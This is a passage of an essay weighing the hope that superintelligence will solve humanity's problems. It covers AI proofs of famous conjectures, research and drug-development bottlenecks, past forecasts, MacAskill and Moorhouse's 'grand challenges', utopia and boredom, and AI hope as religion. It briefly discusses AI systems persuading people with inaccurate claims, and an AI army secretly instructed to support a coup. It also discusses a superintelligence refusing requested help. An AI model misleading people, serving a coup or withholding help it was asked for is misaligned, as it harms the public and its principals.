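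The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
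- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

The result is correct, but it seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model, as Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, noted. The column's writer, Konstantin Kakaes, contrasted Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt, as Torres (2026) reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

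No one yet understands the proof. Alpöge posted a short sketch, but one expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". Written versions of the whole argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. The proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but many mathematicians also wanted to know why it is true, and they can't yet learn that from the proof.

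### When people have to say what was proved

In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a kind of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it with well-tested approximations, but nobody had shown that the exact theory makes mathematical sense, as *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), by the physicist who writes 4 gravitons, explains. In October OpenAI announced a proof that it does for the "pure" theory, which contains the carriers of the force but no matter. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The other half, showing that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, remains open.

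OpenAI gave the proof to the Nobel prizewinner David Gross, who formed a committee of five experts to examine it. They compared the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that it had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but even in a subject this exact, people had to decide what would count as success.

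The third result answers a question about linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. Consider an operator on the plane that doubles the horizontal coordinate of every point and triples the vertical one. It sends each point on the horizontal axis to a point on that axis, so the axis is called an "invariant subspace". Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many complex dimensions, every linear operator leaves some line in place in this way. For decades, mathematicians wondered whether something similar was true in the infinite-dimensional spaces used in quantum mechanics.

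On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem that an internal Claude model had found. It is a rule that maps no closed subspace into itself except the two trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which three checkers accepted. The audit also confirmed that the theorem concerned Hilbert spaces, where distances and angles behave as in ordinary geometry. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples in a wider class of spaces.

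AI has also solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported OpenAI's solution in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November.

*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a more controlled test in physics. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for real, unpublished results that would each take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 percent of the problems, and when the researchers showed it the official answers to the rest, it found subtle errors in them. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer. Raju doesn't plan a second version, because physicists had already sent him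 the hardest problems they could.

Together, these results strongly support premise 1 for problems that have a precise statement and a test of success. A few years ago, a critic could reasonably have expected machines to do no more than assist with such work. The results are weaker evidence about deciding which problems matter or explaining an answer to people, which are also intellectual work.

### Choosing the next experiment

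Deciding what to try next in research is harder to specify than a theorem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same separate coding program ran them throughout so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used for experiments as the best human attempt on each task.

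This supports the argument in *Think Twice* that a better reasoner can learn as much from fewer experiments. The efficiency of the best models had also doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the result comes from only eight tasks, and AI experiments are computer programs that often give clear results within hours. A biologist who chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently would still have to wait for cells to grow.

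### Ideas waiting for a test

Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

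The hours are the scientists' own estimates, and people are often bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. The researchers came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, so two of the three organisations belong to a company that sells AI. A backlog can also grow while testing speeds up. If a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test eight, and now has twenty and tests twelve, it tests 50% more ideas than before, but its backlog grows by eight a month instead of two. The survey is therefore consistent with faster science, but it suggests that thinking has sped up more than testing.

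Results take longer in medicine. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and the protein it acts on. Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a candidate drug, which it announced in early 2021. In a trial that Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Only 18 patients received that dose, too few to settle whether the drug works.

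Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test, on 9 September 2026. The company calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which could mean late 2029 or 2030. Testing would by then have taken about nine years. If an AI had designed the same drug in an afternoon, patients would get it only about a year and a half sooner.

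AI might have saved much more by designing a better drug. Around 90 percent of the drugs companies start testing in people never reach the market. If AI could raise the success rate from 10 percent to 30 percent, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, even if no trial ended sooner. We can't tell from rentosertib whether AI will do this, because it is a single drug and Insilico designed it with the much weaker AI of several years ago.

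### More code than software

Software should be an easy case for the hope, since it can be developed without experiments on mice or patients. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

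The doubling is harder to interpret because the firm ordered it, and developers could have met the target by splitting large changes into smaller ones. The steady rate of reversals is better evidence, because careless work would probably have raised it. But reviewers with twice as much to read may miss more mistakes, which then wouldn't be reversed. A steady rate also means twice as many reversals to deal with. Results from one firm that ordered the increase may not be typical.

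In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Both figures could be true if writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and design, review, testing and agreement take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the release takes 0.36/2.8 + 0.64 = 0.77 of the original time, so a team can make 1.3 times as many releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could make only about 1.6 times as many. The 36 percent is chosen to fit the result, but the calculation shows why more code may add little to finished software.

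Release counts can understate AI's effect, since a team may use AI to put more into each release instead of making more of them. Downloads can lag because new software takes time to find users, and they depend on how much software people want, which no programming tool can change. The two studies are consistent. He and colleagues measured an early stage of the work, and the gains shrank at the later stages that Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined. Together, their results look more like the surge that Max More predicted in 1998 than a singularity.

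### Disagreements between people

The best evidence that AI can ease a political problem comes from experiments on discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive questions. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and used a voting rule to pick one. People then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

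Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This is a modest but useful gain. Arrow's theorem still applied, since the system's designers had to choose a voting rule. The participants also didn't have to give up land or money to agree.

The same skill with words can make politics worse. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to AI systems about political issues. The methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI mediator designed only to produce agreement might therefore do so by misleading people. These were experiments, and it is hard to find a well-documented case of AI ending a real political conflict.

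AI has also started a dispute among mathematicians, the people who benefited most from it, over who should get credit for its contributions. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose such contributions, according to Quanta Magazine. Thousands of people have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June, which calls for credit and responsibility to stay with people. OpenAI puts the company's name on its proofs, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind lists its researchers. Credit affects who gets jobs and grants, so this is a small problem of distribution.

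The Yang–Mills committee ran into the same difficulty. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its proof relied on. They were also criticized for keeping the proof private while they examined it. They later released the remaining material and asked physicists to settle through open discussion how long such a group should be able to withhold results. The blog 4 gravitons had not expected AI to tackle this problem so soon, because it seemed to require persuading people as well as doing mathematics. The mathematics came quickly, but people were still arguing about how to handle it a month later.

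### How good were the forecasts?

The table scores the believers' main dated predictions.

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2000 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, around 2000: AI beyond human level (a target) | 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge (1993): the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed, or arguably right |
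| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence itself | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Kurzweil (2005): machines match human intelligence | 2029 | Still open, and plausible |
| Kurzweil (2005): the singularity | 2045 | Still open |

Yudkowsky's institute never built the machine meant to meet his target. Vinge's prediction has held up better, though a 25-year window is easier to hit than a single date. Anyone who thinks the AI of 2023 needed only more computing power and refinement to become superintelligent could say that the means already existed by then. No system in 2026 surpasses people at everything, as superintelligence requires, but AI progress has matched Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates much more closely than most people would have expected when the two wrote.

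Kurzweil has been less reliable about what technology would do for people. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated 105 predictions for 2019 that Kurzweil had published in 1999, and found more than half false. The forecasts that matter most for premise 3 are not due yet. Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases, for instance, is due between 2031 and 2036.

Some sceptics have done badly too. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the mathematician Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could reproduce mathematical insight. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose thought mathematicians could see that such a statement was true, so they must be doing more than following rules. Anyone who took his argument to mean that computers would never find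 deep new proofs was wrong, though Penrose can still maintain that Claude understands nothing.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which string words together without reference to meaning. This was more a description than a forecast, so it is harder to judge by later results. Torres noted that Aaronson titled his post on Alpöge's result "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis".

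The psychologist Gary Marcus made claims that people can test. In an open letter to Elon Musk in 2022, he named five things that he thought AI would not be able to do by 2029:

- follow a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- cook competently in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check

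Marcus would concede if AI managed three of the tasks. It seems close to managing the fifth, since OpenAI translated its whole Navier–Stokes solution into Lean. The Riemann proof comes near the fourth, because it is 17 million lines of code that checkers accepted, although an expert guided the work. Cooking is probably the task AI is least likely to manage, because it requires handling real pans in an unfamiliar kitchen.

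Kelly's prediction that "not much" would happen the day after a superhuman machine appeared is partly right so far. A great deal happened in mathematics within a few months, but he was writing about subjects that need experiments, and rentosertib's long trials are what he would have expected.

### The pattern so far, and what could change it

AI has achieved most where the work is nearly all thinking and the answer is easy to check. The gains are smaller when somebody has to run a trial, review the code or agree to the result. This pattern fits Jones's model of bottlenecks, in which the tasks that machines can't do limit the overall rate of progress, and it supports premise 1 more strongly than premise 3.

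But results also come faster in mathematics than in medicine. AI first solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and no drug designed by a model that strong could have finished its trials by December. Slow progress in medicine so far is therefore weak evidence about what today's AI will achieve there.

Premise 3 would look much stronger if drugs designed by 2026's AI models passed their trials two or three times as often as other drugs, or if reliable simulations let regulators approve them after much shorter trials. It would also look stronger if software releases and use caught up with the growth in code. In science, a survey that counted completed experiments could show whether laboratories were getting through their backlogs.

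Future results could also weaken the case for machine intelligence. If AI stalled on the mass gap and other open problems in mathematics, where progress isn't held up by a lack of money or lab animals, even the evidence for premise 1 would look weaker. If newer models kept choosing better experiments but the drugs they recommended failed as often as before, medicine probably lacked knowledge of the body that nobody had yet collected.

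## Would a safe superintelligence leave other problems unsolved?

Premise 4 is that once people have safely directed the machine, it will solve the remaining problems. Anyone who believes this should work on alignment and let most other problems wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, calls this the "all or nothing" view, in which either alignment fails and humanity loses control for good, or it succeeds "and then we use it to solve all of our other problems".

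The view goes back to Good's 1965 remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good meant only inventions, which are just some of the things people need, but later writers dropped that limit. When Bostrom's book on superintelligence came out, the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted him as saying that superintelligence was "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether people succeeded or failed. Yudkowsky wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that people might have only one try at getting the first such machine right, "with the future of all intelligent life at stake".

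Few people hold the all-or-nothing view in its pure form. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Barnes's post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* as an example, but Barnes lists ways AI could make even a future without extinction bad, including a single sociopath gaining control and AI systems suffering without arousing anyone's empathy. People probably use the all-or-nothing view to set priorities more often than they would defend it as a belief.

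### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their case against this view with the speed of progress. In March 2025 they estimated that human research effort was growing by about 4 percent a year. A model of given ability was becoming about 10 times cheaper to run each year, and companies were increasing the computing power used to run models about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would multiply AI's research effort by 25 each year. If AI and people each contributed one unit of effort at first, a year later AI would contribute 25 and people still about one, raising the total from 2 to 26. Slow experiments would hold some fields back, but they still expect a century of technological progress within a decade.

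They ask readers to imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. People walk on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

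If change came ten times as fast, people couldn't think ten times as fast to match, and elections, court cases and treaties would still take months or years. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the same changes at normal speed while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers would help a good deal, but people would still have to understand the advice, trust it and agree on what to do.

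They call the most important decisions of such a period "grand challenges". Besides the danger that machines take control, their list includes:

- new weapons, such as deadly drones the size of insects (one for every person on Earth could fit in a large aircraft hangar)
- the resources of space, which the first country or company to arrive might claim for itself
- competition that rewards whoever takes the most risks with safety
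- AI so persuasive that people believe falsehoods, or stop listening to good arguments
- great wealth, which its owners might not share
- discoveries that nobody has imagined yet

Concentrated power, locked-in values and the treatment of digital minds, three other challenges on the list, show most clearly why it may be too late to ask a superintelligence for help.

### Power in too few hands

Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems could do all these jobs and always obeyed, a dictator would no longer need anyone's support. An elected leader could use such systems to take over a democracy. Someone at the company that built the country's automated army could also do so, by hiding instructions in the software.

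If alignment only means that machines obey their operators, it doesn't protect against a coup, because someone planning one would want an obedient army. People also can't count on a superintelligence to undo the coup later. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people who already have some power could use less capable AI to seize the rest before anyone builds a superintelligence. The superintelligence would then belong to them, and they would be unlikely to ask it to restore democracy.

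People can also make some bargains only while they don't know who will win. Suppose the value of a share of the world's resources rises with the square root of its size, so that each extra bit matters less. A guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45 of the value of having everything, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 0.2. A country with a one-in-five chance of building superintelligence first should therefore prefer the guaranteed fifth. But once a country has won, it only loses by sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that the United States and China agree in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The winner might be strong enough to break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making the promise credible would be very hard. They hope that AI can help with that too.

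*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, considers the more optimistic possibility that people with power would come to understand what is truly good and want to bring it about. In that case, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of ending well. But this requires moral truths that can change what a ruler wants. It also requires a ruler who is interested in learning them, and people who seize countries by force usually have not been.

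### Values that nobody can change

Regimes have ended partly because rulers died and their supporters lost faith. AIs that support a regime might never lose faith, and a government could copy them exactly. It could also use AI to find dissenters and detect lies. Better brain technology might even let parents set their children's beliefs for life.

If Bostrom was right that a machine would keep its original goals, it would also keep its makers' moral mistakes. If people had built an obedient superintelligence in 1750, when slavery was legal in much of the world, it might still be enforcing slavery today. We may have equally serious moral blind spots. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition partly so that a machine could move beyond its makers' morals, but this would help only if whoever controls the first superintelligence chose such a plan.

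Waiting to ask a superintelligence for help may not work, because people who have already made their values permanent are unlikely to ask whether those values are wrong. Early rules also tend to last. The Outer Space Treaty has been in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027.

Some permanent commitments would be valuable. If machines could reliably enforce a treaty against biological weapons, every country might be safer. But they would enforce a bad treaty just as reliably, even after everyone who signed it regretted it.

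### Minds that people own

If some AI systems can suffer, companies could create billions of beings whose welfare no law protects. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and its behaviour is a poor guide because companies have commercial reasons to shape it. Customers may prefer companions that seem to have feelings. Companies could also train AI workers to deny having feelings or to say they want to serve, since owners may prefer workers that make no demands. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which are bred to grow fast and kept in vast numbers.

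Giving AI systems rights could also go badly wrong. If every copy of a program had a vote, a program that started from one copy and doubled every day would outnumber all living people in 33 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest considering narrower protections rather than granting as many rights as possible. For example, a conscious system could be allowed to refuse a task for good reasons or ask to leave bad conditions.

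If people leave the question of digital minds' moral status to a superintelligence, any suffering before it answers will already have happened, and industries that depend on unpaid digital workers will have a strong reason to oppose change. A superintelligence would also be an awkward judge, since its answer could affect its own rights and its makers might have trained it to give a particular answer.

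### What can people leave to the machine?

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems can wait. If AI will soon find new drugs far faster than chemists do, extra searching by hand will help only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. They recommend early work when at least one of these is true:

- The problem will arrive before AI is good enough to solve it.
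- The chance to act will disappear before then.
- Work now would make AI's help arrive sooner, reach more people or be easier to use.

An AI-assisted coup meets the first condition, and the bargain between countries that don't yet know who will win meets the second. The third covers some dull but useful jobs, such as changing the rules that stop officials who handle secrets from using the best AI models.

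A believer in premise 4 could reply that people who act early know less, so they may write bad rules for digital minds and then be unable to change them. This is a good argument for temporary rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one, an agreement to send no settlement probes beyond the solar system until people have had time to consider this with a superintelligence's help.

The believer could also doubt that progress would be so fast. If a century of progress took 30 years instead of 10, institutions would have much longer to adapt. But this reply works better for some challenges than for others, since an obedient army would be just as useful to a dictator at the slower pace.

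Finally, the believer could say that a machine in a tyrant's hands was never "safely directed". This defends premise 4, but only by making safe direction depend on constitutions, treaties and elections as well as engineering. People would have to do much of that political work before the superintelligence existed, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, whereas on the all-or-nothing view they can postpone it.

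### How good would the future be?

Even if people avoided every disaster, they might end up with a future much worse than the best possible one. *No Easy Eutopia*, another Forethought essay, describes the view that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and that many others fall far short despite being rich, advanced and full of things we care about. It measures how good a future is by comparing it with a gamble, so a future is half as good as the best if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

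Suppose humanity has a 75 percent chance of surviving, and that its future, if it survives, would be 20 percent as good as the best possible one. Making survival certain would add 25% × 20%, or 5 percent of the best future's value. Making that future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 75% × 80%, or 60 percent.

But the 20 percent figure implies that a safe, pleasant future is no better than a gamble with a 20 percent chance of the best future and an 80 percent chance of extinction. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, so they must think a pleasant future is worth much more than a fifth of the best one. The argument for aiming higher is therefore most persuasive to people who can say what a pleasant future would lack.

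### Fun Theory

According to LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky tried to work out how people could enjoy life when all their needs are easy to satisfy, without running out of challenges and becoming bored. In his first attempt, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he proposed that people could have endless fun if they stayed emotionally involved in an ever-growing supply of new problems.

Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Working out how to solve it is fun, but solving another scrambled cube by the same method is much less fun. A more intelligent mind would get bored sooner, because it would see that a bigger cube or a four-dimensional one is the same problem. But it would also understand problems that it couldn't understand before. Yudkowsky thought that a steady increase in intelligence would open up exponentially more fun, as the step from apes to humans seems to have done.

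He admitted that he couldn't prove this. Someone can write down up to 2ⁿ problems in *n* bits, so each extra bit doubles the limit, but most of those problems may not be interesting. There are infinitely many multiplication sums, for example, but anyone who has learned long multiplication has seen what they all have in common. The supply of fun depends on the number of really different kinds of problem, and nobody has found a way to count them.

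In January 2009 he summarised a longer series of essays as *31 Laws of Fun*. He recommended judging a utopia by a typical day there, after people have got used to it, and not by how good it sounds to someone who is tired and poor. A peasant would be delighted to hear that he need never work again, but might be bored two months later. Several of the laws are about what a superintelligence should leave alone:

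- It should clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges, not remove all work.
- People should do things with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they understand.
- They should plan their own lives, under stable rules that are the same for everyone.
- They should not have to compete with minds vastly superior to their own.
- Telling people something they haven't yet worked out for themselves doesn't always help them.

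Yudkowsky also warned that a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way around it, even to people who refuse to take the easy way. If he is right, a superintelligence can spoil some activities just by being available. A good one would therefore have to leave some problems unsolved, as a parent lets a child finish a jigsaw, and perhaps refuse when people asked for help with them. This fits oddly with the hope that machine intelligence will solve everything.

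### Life in a solved world

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes up the same question. Alexander explains in a review on his blog that earlier writers mostly imagined shallow utopias, where people still have problems but handle them better. In a deep utopia, technology can do anything people want done, so human effort is no longer needed.

The machines could easily supply pleasure, and even a feeling of meaning, by stimulating the brain directly. But many people would regard that as cheating, so Bostrom looks for other ways to spend the time. People could study great art, with improved minds that notice more in it. If they ran out of profound works, they could still enjoy small pleasures that don't wear out. He suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you had a century earlier.

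Other people want effort and a risk of failure, which games and sports can provide. Climbers already go up mountains on foot when they could hire a helicopter. People who need to be useful could take on tasks that only they can do. For example, a grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, and a robot can't do that for them.

Alexander doubts that all of this would survive perfect knowledge. If scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training how much she would lift next year, he thinks the contest would lose its excitement. If people could replace their bodies, the richest competitor might win by buying the best one. If everyone knew which religion was true, worship might feel like a routine duty. He also complains that Bostrom never tells a story set in his utopia, though he isn't sure he could write one himself.

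Chess gives Bostrom some support. Computers have been better than the best human players since the late 1990s, but millions of people still enjoy playing each other. They agree not to use the computer, and weightlifters could likewise agree not to look at the forecast. Such agreements would be harder to keep if cheating became impossible to detect.

In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom compared the decision to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will eventually die without better medicine. How much risk a patient should take depends on what life will be like after the operation. If a thousand-year life became tedious after two hundred years, the benefit would be much smaller and would justify much less risk.

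### Is some struggle worth keeping?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become tedious. His example was Elina Makropulos, a woman in a Czech play who has been 42 years old for 300 years. Everything that could happen to someone of her character has already happened to her, and she lets herself die. Williams doubted that she could still see the future as her own if she changed enough to find new interests. Vinge reached a similar conclusion about minds that live for thousands of years. But Williams's argument is about living forever, and it gives little reason to refuse another hundred years of life.

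George Orwell made a different objection, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Serious Stories*. Orwell thought people could hardly imagine happiness except as relief from effort or pain. He pointed out that a poor family in Dickens can be happy with a roast goose, while people in fictional utopias never seem cheerful. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, adds that the worst torments in Greek myth came from having no purpose. One of its examples is Sisyphus, who had to push a rock uphill forever, but people in a utopia would be free to stop doing something pointless.

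The usual reply is that these critics romanticise suffering. Yudkowsky argues that the world contains too much pain. Nobody designed it to contain the right amount, and it isn't plausible that it contains exactly that amount or too little. No one proposes spreading malaria to give doctors a purpose. The British philosopher David Pearce goes further and wants to abolish all suffering. He would use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to replace pain with different degrees of bliss, so that people would still have reasons to prefer one thing to another.

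There is a little evidence that people can be happy without pain as a contrast. Yudkowsky had never heard of anyone born unable to feel pain who found a lack of pleasure unbearable instead. *Emancipatory Suffering Abolitionism* (2024) cites Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation who has felt almost no pain or anxiety, and argues that she is no less kind or sincere for it. She has also burned herself without noticing, so people without pain would need some other warning of injury. A few unusual people can't show how a whole society without pain would fare, but they count against the idea that everyone needs pain to enjoy life.

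They are weaker evidence about struggle, because a person who feels no pain can still work hard, fail and try again. Yudkowsky preferred a middle course that keeps this distinction. He would remove the kinds of pain that destroy people, such as torture, starvation and grinding misery, and make people stronger so they could bear the rest. People might still have broken legs and broken hearts, "but no broken people". He admitted that he might only be afraid of a bigger change, and that children raised in such a world might want to remove heartbreak too.

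People would also have to decide how much danger to allow. Alexander's favourite idea in *Deep Utopia* is a zone with no machines to rescue anyone, where someone could climb a mountain at real risk of death. He asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse, changes her mind and calls for help. A guaranteed rescue would mean the risk was never real, but refusing to rescue her would mean letting someone die who is begging to live. A superintelligence could save her, but people would still disagree about whether the law should let her give up her right to be rescued before she sets out.

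## Is the hope a religion in technological form?

Bostrom imagines a solved world in which nobody has to work, suffer or die, and Christians have long expected much the same of heaven. Critics therefore accuse people who hope for such a world of technological salvationism, the belief that technology will save people from death, scarcity and suffering, as religions have promised to do.

The accusation that this hope is a religion combines three claims: that the idea grew out of Christianity, that it has the same parts as a religious story about the end of the world, and that it gives believers what religion gives other people, such as comfort and a purpose. Each can be true without the others, and all three could be true even if the forecast turned out to be right.

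### Did the idea come from Christianity?

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble made the fullest case that the hope descends from religion. He traced modern enthusiasm for machines to Christians who saw technology as a "means of reversing the effects of the Fall" (Samuel Loncar's phrase, quoted in The New Atlantis). Noble started in the ninth century with the philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who thought practical crafts could help people recover their original likeness to God. He followed the idea through medieval monks to nuclear weapons, space flight and AI. His clearest example is Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people had lost both their innocence and their power over nature at the Fall, and that religion could partly restore the first, and the arts and sciences the second.

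The philosopher John Gray argued in *Black Mass* (2007) that the modern belief in progress is left over from Christianity. Many ancient writers thought history moved in cycles. Christians taught that it was heading for an end that would put everything right, and in Gray's view revolutionaries kept this view of history after they stopped believing in God. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), he described Bolsheviks who expected science to abolish death. One of them, Leonid Krasin, tried to preserve Lenin's body by freezing it. Gray also holds that knowledge accumulates but goodness doesn't, so people can lose any moral or political gain. That would be a serious objection to premise 2 even if he were wrong about the origin of the belief in progress.

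The political scientist Henry Farrell has suggested other precursors. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) compares general AI to the philosopher's stone, the substance Renaissance alchemists hoped would produce gold and endless life. The alchemists persuaded the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II to spend his realm's money on the search. Farrell's earlier essay, *The Singularity is Nigh!*, discusses Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct the progress of science. The movement broke up into feuding sects.

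Saint-Simon is good evidence for Gray's argument, since he set out to build a religion. The alchemists are weaker evidence for Noble's, because people wanted to be rich and live forever long before Christianity, so these wishes need not have come from it. In the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which Mesopotamian scribes wrote down more than 3,000 years ago, the hero finds a plant that makes old people young and then loses it to a snake.

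The believers' own backgrounds don't settle whether the hope is religious either. Good's parents were Polish Jews, and Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. Yudkowsky instead traced his cause to libertarian science fiction, which he traced to science and engineering. But people can absorb religious ideas without noticing. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, used Japan to show how this might work. In Shinto, the country's native religion, objects as well as people have spiritual power, and Shinto priests often performed rites when factories installed their first robots. The Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada said that people there think of a machine as "a friend or partner". American popular writers, meanwhile, looked forward to leaving their bodies and moving into machines.

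The claim about descent predicts a difference like this, but Japan and America differ in many ways besides religion. Geraci called such research a tentative first step and said nobody knew how India's religions might affect robotics there. A stronger test would be to ask AI researchers in several countries what they expect from superintelligence and check whether those from Christian or Jewish backgrounds expect more.

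### The parts of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most careful case that this hope shares a structure with religion. He compared popular science books, mainly by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He called the modern genre "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, listed what the two have in common: a division between mind and body, a feeling of being trapped in the worse half, a glorious new world to come, and a new kind of body to live in there. God gives the faithful angelic bodies in the ancient texts, while people copy their minds into machines in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. Both writers also expected future minds to simulate the dead so exactly that they would live again.

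The match is close, but it is based on those particular books. Geraci noted that even some similar authors disagreed, such as Kevin Warwick, who expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Good did not promise anyone eternal life in his 1965 paper. The table compares the views of a wider range of believers with six features of an apocalypse.

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Believers in the hope | Fit |
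|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen state | Sin has corrupted the world | Bodies are frail and minds are slow, but nobody is to blame | Partial |
| Coming transformation | God will soon replace this world | Superintelligence will change everything, perhaps soon | Close |
| Immortality | The faithful receive bodies that never die | Kurzweil, Moravec and Yudkowsky hope for endless life; Good and Amodei don't promise it | Close for some |
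| An elect | God saves the people he has chosen | Everyone shares the same fate | Poor |
| Judgment | People get what they deserve | Beliefs and conduct make no difference | Poor |
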